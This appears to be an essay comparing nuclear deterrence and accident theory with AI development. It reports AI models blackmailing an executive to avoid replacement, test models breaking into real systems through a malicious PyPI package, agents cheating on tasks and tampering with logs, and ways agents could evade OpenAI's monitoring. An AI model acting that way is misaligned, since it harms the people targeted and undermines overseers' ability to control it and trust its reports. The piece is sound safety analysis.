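*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), an Anthropic study, tested how 16 models from several companies behaved when they had a reason to harm their employer. In one scenario, the model managed email at a fictional company and read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model at five o'clock that afternoon. Its instructions also gave it a goal that conflicted with the company's new plans.

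Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. When the researchers removed both the conflict and the planned replacement, the models almost never blackmailed the executive. Telling the models not to behave this way made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it.

The executive was going to replace the model however well it behaved, so the planned replacement wasn't a deterrent threat in Schelling's sense. The experiment fits Salib and Goldstein's argument that an AI with nothing to gain from complying has little reason to comply. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, citing the risk of models resisting shutdown as one reason. This promise could give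 a model more to gain from complying, but only if the model believes it and cares about being kept in storage.

Later models did much better. *Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had resorted to blackmail in this test, and that training worked better when it taught the reasons for good behavior as well as giving examples. This is encouraging, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to a real threat. When Lynch and colleagues had asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was a test. A newer model might behave well only because it recognized this well-known scenario.

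In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games against each other. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do, and then chose an action from an escalation ladder based on Kahn's. The action didn't have to match the announcement.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model gave in or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than compliance. GPT-5.2 held back in games without a deadline and lost them all, but when there was a deadline, it escalated sharply and won 75 percent of its games. Its behavior in the open-ended games was therefore a poor guide to how it would act under a deadline.

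These results don't show that the models wanted to survive or to win a nuclear war. A language model told to play a national leader may act like a leader in a thriller, and it loses nothing when a fictional city is destroyed. Payne's models were also acting for invented governments, so the games are better evidence about using AI to advise a president than about deterring an AI with goals of its own.

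But role-play shows what a model can do in a given situation. If a company gives a model access to real email, a blackmail threat it sends while playing a part can still harm the executive who receives it. Researchers can also change one detail of a scenario at a time, which nobody could do with a real Cold War crisis. They could compare how a model behaves when it will be replaced regardless, when it will be replaced only if it misbehaves, and when it has been offered payment.

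There is already a little evidence about payment. *Using deals to find misalignment in current AI models*, a funding application, reports that offering incentives to current models did not make them better at finding misalignment. Those models may not respond to incentives, or they may already have been doing their best. Researchers can't run such an experiment on an AI that has a real chance of taking over, so they can't test the behavior that matters most.

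### Changing the adversary

American strategists had to accept Soviet goals as they were, but AI developers choose the training data and the behavior they reward, so they can try to build an AI without the goal of taking over.

In the takeover calculation, this means reducing the value of a takeover to the AI, which was set at 100. If a takeover would be worth only 40, the AI complies until its chance of success reaches 75 percent, even without any punishment. If a takeover would be worth less than the 30 it gets from complying, it complies however capable it becomes. Threats and payments can't achieve that, because both will stop working on a sufficiently capable AI. This is the best argument for putting most of the effort into training.

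Oversight reduces a misaligned AI's chance of success. Developers can limit its access to networks, record what it does, and have people or other AI systems check its work. This is deterrence by denial if the AI notices the safeguards and gives up, but unlike a threat, a good safeguard still works if the AI doesn't notice it or doesn't care. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, argue that even a superintelligence would have to operate within the limits of computation, information theory and physics. Engineers can base safeguards on those limits, although a safeguard that is sound in theory can still fail if it is installed badly.

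During the Cold War, the United States had only weak ways to change or examine its adversary's intentions. It could broadcast radio programs into the Soviet Union and hope for better leaders, but it couldn't retrain Khrushchev, read a record of his reasoning, or run a thousand copies of him through the Cuban missile crisis to see how many would launch nuclear weapons. AI developers can do something like all three with an AI, but they can't assume that the record is honest or that good behavior in a test will continue outside it.

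Prevention can also conflict with deterrence. In Salib and Goldstein's game, retraining counts as an attack on an AI that already has its own goals, so a company that promises to leave a cooperative AI alone gives up some of its ability to correct it. The company could compromise by storing the original model and retraining a copy. But it would be much safer to correct bad goals while the AI is still too weak to resist and its developers don't yet need its agreement.

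## Does fear of disaster make organisations safe?

Correcting an AI while it is still weak depends on its developers noticing a problem and acting on it. People might expect fear of a catastrophic mistake to make developers careful. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan argued for years about whether fear has that effect on the people who run nuclear weapons. In their book *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, they debate whether the world would be more dangerous if more countries had the bomb. The answer depends largely on whether an organisation can reliably do what its leaders desperately want it to do.

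### Waltz and the cautious ruler

Waltz (1981) argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that governments start wars carelessly when they expect to survive them. Britain and France entered the Crimean War with little information because they expected an easy victory. A government considering nuclear war is unsure whether it will survive, not just whether it will win, as in a conventional war. Its leaders don't need a good estimate of the damage, because the prospect of losing two cities deters them about as much as the prospect of losing ten.

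On this argument, a ruler need only be "sensitive to costs" to be deterred, even if he is cruel and badly informed. Waltz discussed Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, whom Western writers often called too irrational to have the bomb. Both became cautious when foreign governments threatened their hold on power. Amin, for example, stopped goading Britain once it seemed that British troops might come.

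Waltz thought the same fear would make governments look after their weapons. New nuclear states would have "every incentive" to do so, since a warhead that hit another country by accident could bring retaliation. They would also have fewer weapons to look after. A small power might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies, and let its enemies guess which were which. The older nuclear powers had kept control of their first crude weapons when they were most hostile to each other, and Waltz saw no reason to expect newcomers to do worse. He conceded that nobody could promise that nuclear weapons would never be used.

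### Sagan and the organisation under the ruler

Sagan agreed that leaders want to avoid nuclear war, but his reply, *More Will Be Worse*, argues that Waltz confused what rational states should do with what real ones will do. Large organisations, rather than presidents, guard warheads and watch radar screens, and their rationality is limited. They can't think through every situation afresh, so they follow routines, look for trouble where they have found it before, and often settle for the first acceptable solution.

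The Egyptian air force feared a surprise attack in June 1967 and took precautions against one, but Israel used the routine of those precautions to decide when to strike. Egypt had about twice as many combat aircraft as Israel, and President Nasser thought this would deter an attack. The Egyptians expected any strike to come at dawn, so they flew patrols every morning until 7:30. The Israelis noticed this and attacked at 7:45, when the patrols had landed to refuel and the pilots were at breakfast. They destroyed most of the Egyptian air force within hours.

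People in an organisation also want different things. In 1992, a programmer at the Ignalina nuclear power plant in Lithuania reported a virus in the computer that ran its safety systems. Investigators concluded that he had put it there himself to earn a bonus for improving safety. Commanders may care about safety but also about readiness, budgets and promotion. After an accident, they have reason to blame a junior operator, since firing someone is cheaper than redesigning a system and draws attention away from their own decisions. Operators know this, so they have reason not to report their mistakes.

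Sagan also expected military officers to favour preventive war more than civilians do, because officers are trained to take the initiative and defeat the enemy, and are not responsible for the political aftermath. General Anderson's offer in 1950 to destroy the Soviet atomic sites fits this view, although the Air Force suspended him for it. Waltz thought soldiers might be more cautious than civilians, because they dislike fighting under unfamiliar conditions and nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would be like.

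The best thing about Sagan's argument is that it applies even when nobody is malicious or irrational. Everyone involved could dread nuclear war and still help to cause one by following a procedure written for a different situation.

### Two theories of accidents

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used the history of American nuclear forces to test two theories about hazardous technology. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the first, normal accident theory, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow thought most people drew the wrong lesson from the accident when they concluded that the industry needed better training and equipment. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his summary: "The system caused the accident, not the operators."

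Perrow's theory classifies systems by two properties. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't readily understand. It has tight coupling if its steps follow each other quickly in a fixed order, with little slack for anyone to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a committee can meet a week late without much harm. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant has both properties, so small faults can combine in ways that confuse its operators and spread before they work out what is happening. Perrow concluded that such a system will eventually have a serious accident, however hard its staff try to prevent one.

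He also saw a dilemma in managing these systems. Their complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, but their tight coupling requires strict central control, and an organisation can't easily have both.

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts began with the opposite observation, that some organisations run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. According to Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, they and their colleagues studied nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid. They found organisations that investigated near misses, worried when nothing went wrong, practised for surprises, and let any staff member halt operations. This work became high-reliability theory. According to Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, its answer to Perrow's dilemma is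 to centralise goals and decentralise decisions. A deckhand on a carrier can act without waiting for orders because training has given the whole crew the same goals.

The theories make different predictions about the same safeguards. Sagan sided with Perrow, but made Perrow's theory more pessimistic by adding the point about competing interests.

| Safeguard | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory, with Sagan's additions |
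|---|---|---|
| Leaders who put safety first | The organisation follows their lead | Units pursue their own goals, often out of sight |
| Backups | They make up for parts that fail | They add complexity and can hide faults or fail together |
| A strong shared culture | Staff act safely without supervision | Staff protect the organisation's reputation and ignore outsiders |
| Learning from mistakes | Accidents become rarer | Blame and secrecy hide the lessons |

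American nuclear forces are a hard test for the pessimists because they were well funded, run by professional officers under firm civilian control, and had a strong reason to be careful. If they had serious safety problems, poorer and less stable countries would probably have worse ones.

### Three errors in October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is Waltz's best example of nuclear caution, since Kennedy and Khrushchev were both frightened and backed away from war. Sagan looked at what their subordinates were doing during the crisis.

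The Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and long-range missiles, put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. It then fired the tenth over the Pacific because a test was scheduled for that day. Nobody responsible seems to have considered that the Soviets might know about the warheads and mistake the launch for an attack.

At Malmstrom in Montana, officers rigged their Minuteman missiles so they could launch them without higher authorisation. This was a serious breach of the safety rules. When investigators came after the Cuban missile crisis, somebody altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out.

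On 28 October, the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) was told that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had inserted a test tape that simulated an attack, and officers in the control room mistook it for a real one. They discovered the mistake only when there was no explosion in Tampa.

None of these errors would have led directly to nuclear war. The Soviets would have had to notice the Vandenberg launch, misread it and decide to act on it, and NORAD couldn't order a nuclear attack. But the errors support Sagan's account of how organisations behave, because the first came from a routine, the second from officers who valued readiness over safety, and the third from a confusing system. They also count against the idea that fear makes everyone careful, since people can hardly have been more afraid of nuclear war than they were that month. According to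 Sagan, the military didn't change the procedures, and its commands repeated the risky operations during the nuclear alert of October 1973.

### The bomber over Thule

The United States built a radar station at Thule in Greenland to give early warning of Soviet missiles. The Strategic Air Command worried that if the station went silent, it would not know whether the cause was a broken link or a Soviet bomb. NORAD installed sensors at the base that would report a nuclear explosion. The Strategic Air Command also wanted its own confirmation, so it kept a B-52 circling overhead whose crew could see whether the base was still there. The bomber carried hydrogen bombs because it was also part of the force that stayed in the air ready to attack.

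On 21 January 1968, foam cushions that a pilot had stowed over a heating vent caught fire in one of these bombers. The crew bailed out, and the aircraft crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

If the crash had caused a nuclear explosion, the radar link might have gone dead, the sensors would have detected a nuclear blast and radio contact with the bomber would have ended. Every source would have pointed to a Soviet attack, when the cause was the aircraft sent to prevent a false alarm. Sagan writes that nobody at the Pentagon or the Strategic Air Command had imagined this. The bombs' designers had made a nuclear explosion unlikely in a crash, so the accident is better evidence of poor planning than of a narrow escape.

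It is also good evidence that fear does not always favour safety. The bomber was over Thule because American commanders were afraid of missing a real attack. As *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* explains, Americans demanded that their nuclear forces always work when needed and never go off by accident. Fear of the enemy is a reason to keep weapons armed, airborne and quick to fire, while fear of accidents is a reason not to. A commander whose job is to retaliate will usually fear the enemy more than an accident.

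### Six minutes in 1979

At about three in the morning on 9 November 1979, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told by telephone that the Soviet Union had launched 250 missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. He didn't wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead within half an hour. He was about to call the president when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm.

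Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and many later accounts repeat this. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the story a distortion. Software simulating a Soviet attack was running on NORAD's computers for a test, and it somehow reached the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. That makes it harder to fix than a mistake by a careless technician, who could easily be replaced, and close to the kind of accident Perrow had in mind.

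Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, found the episode reassuring. In his report to Carter, which Odom (1979) passed on to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*, Brown wrote that officers noticed anomalies within a minute and dismissed the alarm in under six. Satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him, but no nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown wrote that officials had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without warning.

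On 3 June 1980, warning displays falsely showed two and then 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD kept its computers running in the same way to find the fault. The error recurred on 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) reported the second false alarm to Brzezinski that day. Officials blamed a 46-cent computer chip, though it did not fail again in tests.

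Brown's promise was true in a narrow sense, since the test computer didn't cause the 1980 alarms. But those alarms show that fixing the latest fault helps little when a system can fail in many ways. Brown now warned Carter to expect more false alarms from unrelated malfunctions, and put his confidence in the people reading the displays. Those people did well on all three occasions. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that tensions were low in 1979, which made officers more sceptical. They might have been less sceptical in October 1962.

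### Why backups disappoint

Suppose a warning system has three safeguards against a false alarm, and each fails once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But if 5 percent of failures have a cause that defeats all three at once, such as the loss of a shared power supply or a bomber crash, the probability of a shared failure is 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000. Each safeguard still fails only once in 100 times, but all three are about 500 times more likely to fail together than the designers thought.

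More generally, if each of *n* safeguards fails with probability *p*, and a share *c* of failures defeats them all, the chance of total failure is:

*P* = *cp* + ((1 − *c*)*p*)^*n*

Adding safeguards shrinks only the second term, which is already tiny. A fourth safeguard would lower the odds of failure from about one in 1,997 to one in 2,000. Cutting the share of failures that have a common cause from 5 percent to 1 percent would lower them to about one in 10,000. It is therefore usually better to make the existing safeguards more independent than to add another.

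Redundancy worked as it should in 1979, because the satellites and radars sent their data to the Strategic Air Command without going through the computer that had gone wrong. The bomber monitoring the radar base at Thule was a less independent check than it looked, because it could have crashed into the base and destroyed it.

Backups can also do harm. The psychologist James Reason argued that layers of defence protect a plant against single failures but make it harder for its operators to understand. People may also relax when they know that others are on duty. In a 2004 paper about guards at nuclear sites, Sagan gave an example in which one guard has a 75 percent chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points, so that with six guards each one's chance is zero.

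Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that this result comes from the numbers Sagan chose. If each new guard instead cuts the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level, the chance of stopping an attack rises to about 92 percent with five guards and then declines slowly. If the cut is only 5 percent, the chance soon approaches 100 percent. More guards might even make each one braver, since some guards at American plants said they would run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. Bunn recommended measuring the effect in mock attacks. He is right that theory alone can't determine how many guards are too many, but his objection doesn't address common failures, which keep the risk above some minimum whatever the guards' morale.

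### What would count as proof?

No accident has led to nuclear war, but this doesn't rule out Sagan's theory. A system with a one-in-2,000 chance of failing each serious test would get through 400 of them without a disaster 82 percent of the time. Sagan's critics can still cite the record, and he accepted that the military had done better than "we should have reasonably expected". Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once while Waltz has to be right every time. Though unfair to Waltz in a debate, this difference is quite a good reason for a government to plan as if Sagan were right.

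A stronger reply is that safeguards improved after things went wrong. The US government ended routine flights with nuclear weapons after the Thule crash, and weapons designers developed more stable explosives. NORAD had apparently learned from the false alarm of November 1979, because it launched no fighters during the one in June 1980. The US Navy adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of them, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard.

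Sagan concludes that the learning was patchy. Civilians ended the flights, but the Strategic Air Command still planned to send armed bombers over Thule in a future crisis. The cases suggest that organisations learn more from failures they can't hide. Plutonium on Danish territory and a destroyed airliner led to reforms, while the officers at Malmstrom kept their secret and the procedures stayed the same. If so, how much organisations learn depends heavily on whether outsiders find out, and neither fear nor good intentions can guarantee that.

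Normal accident theory is also hard to prove wrong, because its supporters can count any accident as confirmation and say, if none happens, that one is still to come. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that it covers very few accidents and defines its terms badly, and that bringing in interest groups and power, much as Sagan did, replaces the theory instead of extending it. These are fair criticisms of the claim that accidents are inevitable. They apply less to Sagan's more specific predictions, that organisations will hide errors and that backups will sometimes cause the failures they are meant to prevent, because historians can check those in the archives.

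High-reliability theory is similarly hard to disprove, because when a supposedly reliable organisation has a disaster, the theory's defenders can say that it had stopped being a high-reliability organisation. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt to reconcile the two theories by looking at how organisations change over time. An organisation starts out careful, but its staff drift away from the written procedures because nothing goes wrong and shortcuts save effort. High-reliability theory describes the careful years, while normal accident theory describes what happens when an emergency suddenly requires everyone to work closely together again and they can't. This account is plausible, but it can't be used to predict how long the careful years will last.

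Leveson, Dulac and colleagues think that both schools confuse reliability with safety. In the 1979 alarm, for example, NORAD's network reliably sent a false warning to every command post it was supposed to reach, and a more reliable network would have done the same.

The dispute is now mostly about how often catastrophic accidents are likely to happen. Sagan showed that fear of disaster did not make American nuclear forces as safe as the public believed, but he couldn't show whether a catastrophic accident was likely within 50 years or 5,000. Waltz and Sagan disagreed less about what a nuclear state should build. Waltz thought a handful of well-hidden weapons would deter almost anyone. Sagan wanted the United States and Russia to become more like some of the new nuclear states, with very small arsenals, weapon parts stored away from the missiles and bombers, and civilian organisations in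 control of the warheads. These changes would give people time to find out that an alarm was false, though a government that feared a surprise attack might not be willing to wait.

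## Which theory of accidents fits AI developers?

The heads of several leading AI companies have said or implied that AI might cause human extinction. If Waltz's reasoning about nuclear rulers applies to AI developers, people who believe this will check their safeguards carefully and slow down when something looks wrong. If Sagan's applies, competition, secrecy and routine will defeat their good intentions. There is now some evidence to compare with these predictions. In 2026, models from several AI companies attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

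Waltz's argument is weaker for AI companies than for governments. Rulers who are careful with warheads directly protect themselves from retaliation, but a careful AI company is still exposed to its rivals' mistakes. Suppose six companies each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A company that made its own work perfectly safe would cut the total risk only from about 5.9 to 4.9 percent, and it might lose customers to the other five.

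### Tests that reached the real internet

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that the search had missed.

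In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests.

In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 found an invented company's instructions to install a software package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under the missing package's name on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in less than an hour. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package stole the scanner's credentials, and Claude used them to get into the security company's database, although nothing in the test had mentioned that company.

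This chain of events fits Perrow's idea of interactive complexity, because a security test and a malware scanner, both meant to make computers safer, combined in a way neither owner had planned. But the coupling was looser than Perrow's theory requires. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so people had time to step in, but nobody was watching. The open connection was also an ordinary fault that a check could have found. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence. A high-reliability theorist would call these accidents preventable, and would probably be right.

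In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It revised that view in September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that it had interpreted the evidence in ways that let it continue. Another model had stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, which Anthropic first found encouraging, but that model carried on in most reruns.

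Anthropic also explained how it chose which version of Mythos 5 to release. One version had been trained with exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when it had no legitimate way to finish a task. The company worried that these exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. Safety tests showed only a small difference, so Anthropic released the more usable version, a decision it now considers a mistake. This is strong evidence for Sagan's view, because the mistake didn't require recklessness. The staff had imperfect information and chose the version they thought customers would prefer.

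Anthropic's response also supports high-reliability theory. The two victims it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the attacks, so it might have been able to keep the incidents quiet. Instead it published them, paused its cybersecurity tests, and asked its partners to check that each test environment was sealed before using it. In a simulation based on the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, which is a real improvement but still a high rate. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave outside a simulation.

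Anthropic had already made a serious effort before the incidents came to light. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. It found several weaknesses, but none that severely undermined the company's main claims about risk. Sagan had warned that organisations look for trouble where they have found it before, and Anthropic says its own effort overlooked tests, especially those that outside partners ran.

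CNN and The Indian Express report that Meta and Google have confirmed similar incidents, so bad management at one company is not enough to explain what went wrong.

### Hugging Face and OpenAI's monitoring

The OpenAI incident was more complex than Anthropic's. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents used an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had put them in separate test environments. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task in a cybersecurity test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages.

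The attack on Hugging Face involved about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder, or about one every 12 seconds. At least a week passed between the first problematic behavior and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Both of Perrow's conditions were present, since supposedly separate parts had interacted and events moved much faster than the people in charge did.

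*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week review that began the day OpenAI disclosed the attack. David Rein of METR and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research examined how OpenAI monitored the agents it used internally, and whether those agents could disable or evade the monitoring. According to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026), they estimated that the system could check between 75 and 94 percent of the agent activity of OpenAI's strongest models. When the review began, the system did not cover reinforcement learning training. The reviewers also found several ways an agent could have avoided detection.

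The gaps in monitoring probably had more to do with priorities and routine than with complexity, because OpenAI already knew how to monitor agents but had not yet done so everywhere. However, its staff had found one of the gaps before the reviewers arrived, and fixed it during the review. In late October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) announced that the company now monitored every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, though the reviewers have not checked this.

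Letting outsiders look for faults is what a high-reliability organisation should do, and it partly answers Sagan's worry about secrecy. The reviewers saw internal code and interviewed about a dozen employees, but they used OpenAI's devices, had an escort, and published a report from which OpenAI had removed some details. Withholding instructions for evading a monitor is reasonable, but the public still has to trust OpenAI's judgement about what else to disclose.

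OpenAI's leaders have also accepted delays, as Waltz would expect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that the company paused internal access to a model after seeing failures that its tests had missed. Sam Altman later told the journalist Alex Heath, in a report quoted by the newsletter thezvi, that OpenAI had paused Astra's training for two weeks and was holding back a larger run because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Two weeks is a meaningful delay in a race, but both pauses came after something had gone wrong, and Waltz's theory requires fear to prevent the first accident as well as later ones.

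In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers write a structured safety argument before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to 卜's Chinese-language article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another member of the team writes a dissenting report, each senior reviewer can veto the run, and training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alarm in time. The automatic stop may be the most valuable part because it doesn't rely on a manager with a deadline to be cautious. The veto is less dependable because the reviewers, such as the head of research and the chief scientist, all work for the company that wants the model.

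### How a shortcut becomes normal

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) explains how capable people can drift towards disaster without noticing. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalised deviance while studying the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had seen on earlier flights that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters. Each time the shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather might make the seals fail. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

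Barkett and colleagues find four causes of this drift in past disasters. Under production pressure, people who want caution have to prove that something is dangerous, when others should have to prove that it is safe. A run of successes creates false confidence. Divided responsibilities keep warnings from reaching people who could act on them. Finally, regulators become too close to the companies they oversee. For example, before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the government was supposed to supervise. Barkett and colleagues think all four causes are present in AI companies.

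Anthropic has described a similar problem. By spring 2026, its staff were producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. Some environments let a model earn rewards by cheating, which can teach it to misbehave elsewhere. Automated monitors flagged faulty environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use too long. During the April freeze, the company flagged more than 10 percent of its environments for various problems.

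However, the same company had thrown away three days of training in February after noticing that a model was gaming its rewards. If deviance had become fully normal there, the company would have kept going. Barkett and colleagues chose three cases that ended in disaster, and they acknowledge that such cases show how drift happens, not how often it ends in failure. Production pressure and divided responsibilities are common in successful organisations too. Their paper is therefore more useful as a list of things to look for than as a prediction that AI developers will fail.

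They recommend letting safety staff stop a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship. They also want investigators like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, who work independently of the airlines and publish their findings in full. METR's investigation of the Anthropic incidents is a step in that direction, since employees may share confidential information with it. But METR needed Anthropic's agreement to investigate, while the Board can investigate an accident without the airline's consent.

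Researchers had made related arguments before there were such incidents to study. Dietterich argued in 2018 that people and AI doing dangerous work together must function as a high-reliability organisation. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) listed organisational failures among four main sources of catastrophe and also discussed *Challenger*.

### How much risk would another industry accept?

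Jackson starts from Perrow's conclusion and assumes a future of "normal AI accidents". Companies are adding fast, unpredictable agents to infrastructure that Perrow already considered prone to accidents. Jackson therefore judges a country's AI strategy by its benefits minus the harm from accidents.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leading country gains 100 a year from AI but loses 40 to accidents. A more resilient rival starts two years later, gains 90 a year and loses only 15. The leader nets 60 a year and the rival 75, so the rival's total catches up ten years after the leader started. In this way, safety could help a country compete. Jackson applies this reasoning to accidents that people survive, so it gives a company little guidance on a risk that could end the competition.

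For those risks, MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (December 2025) compares AI with industries that have long experience with danger. Its author used to assess risks at ExxonMobil.

| Danger | Probability |
|---|---|
| One death from a single hazard at a well-run refinery, per year | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Death of the crew on a NASA mission, highest risk accepted | 1 in 270 |
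| Igniting the atmosphere with an atomic bomb, the limit above which Arthur Compton would have quit the Manhattan Project | 3 in 1 million |
| Human extinction from AI, median expert estimate in a 2023 survey | 5 to 10 percent |

The comparison is rough because the refinery figure covers one hazard in one year, while the AI estimate covers a whole field with no time limit. The AI estimate is also opinion, whereas Compton's colleagues could calculate whether the atmosphere would burn. Even so, 5 percent is more than 16,000 times Compton's limit, and these differences would have to be enormous to account for the gap. The engineer knew of no major AI company that had published an estimate of the risk remaining after its precautions.

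The essay's distinction between evident and hidden failures may be more useful to a developer. A driver notices a flat tyre at once, but may not discover that the spare is flat until they need it. If developers train a model to pass a test for deception, they may teach it to deceive more skilfully, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one. This is a serious problem for high-reliability theory, because an organisation can't learn from near misses it doesn't see. One of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed from January until August, even though the model hadn't tried to conceal it.

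### Safeguards against something that looks for gaps

Perrow wrote about valves and pumps, which have no goals, whereas an AI can search for a way around a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard stops all but one in 10,000 attempts. If an ordinary fault tests it once a year, it will probably hold for thousands of years. An agent that made 17,600 independent attempts, equal to the number of automated actions in the Hugging Face attack, would have an 83 percent chance of getting through at least once, and could then tell other agents how it did so.

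Partial monitoring also works less well against an AI with a goal. A monitor that covers 90 percent of a system's activity has a chance to catch 90 percent of random failures, but it may catch none if the system can exploit the gaps. METR wants OpenAI's monitoring to withstand "deliberate, strategic, and sustained attacks" from the company's own agents, according to Constantin, and few factory alarms have to meet that standard.

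Anthropic found no sign that the Claude models tried to hide evidence or pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks, so the models behaved more like reckless employees than saboteurs. The OpenAI agents were more deceptive. Greenblatt reports that they tried to tamper with logs, apparently to get credit for a test they had cheated on.

Sagan's theory explains this better than Perrow's. Sagan expected people inside an organisation to pursue their own aims, as the Lithuanian programmer did by planting a virus to earn a bonus, and his theory can also cover an AI that cheats for a higher score. But few employees would join such a scheme, and most would fear being caught, whereas about 1,200 agents used the message board in a week.

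An AI's mistakes can also spread to the systems that monitor it. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. The newest ones, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught them. But another would probably have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because it read the model's reasoning and accepted the claim that everything was a simulation. The same false belief would have misled both the model and its monitor. Shared failures of this kind made nuclear backups disappointing, and adding more monitors that reason in the same way would do little to prevent them.

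### Can anyone write a specification for AGI?

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in 2021 that AI developers could avoid catastrophe by adopting the safety practices of other engineering fields. He thought people worried about extinction were making a very foolish mistake by rejecting those practices. The next year, he proposed writing hundreds of pages on how AI should behave in different applications and how much error would be acceptable.

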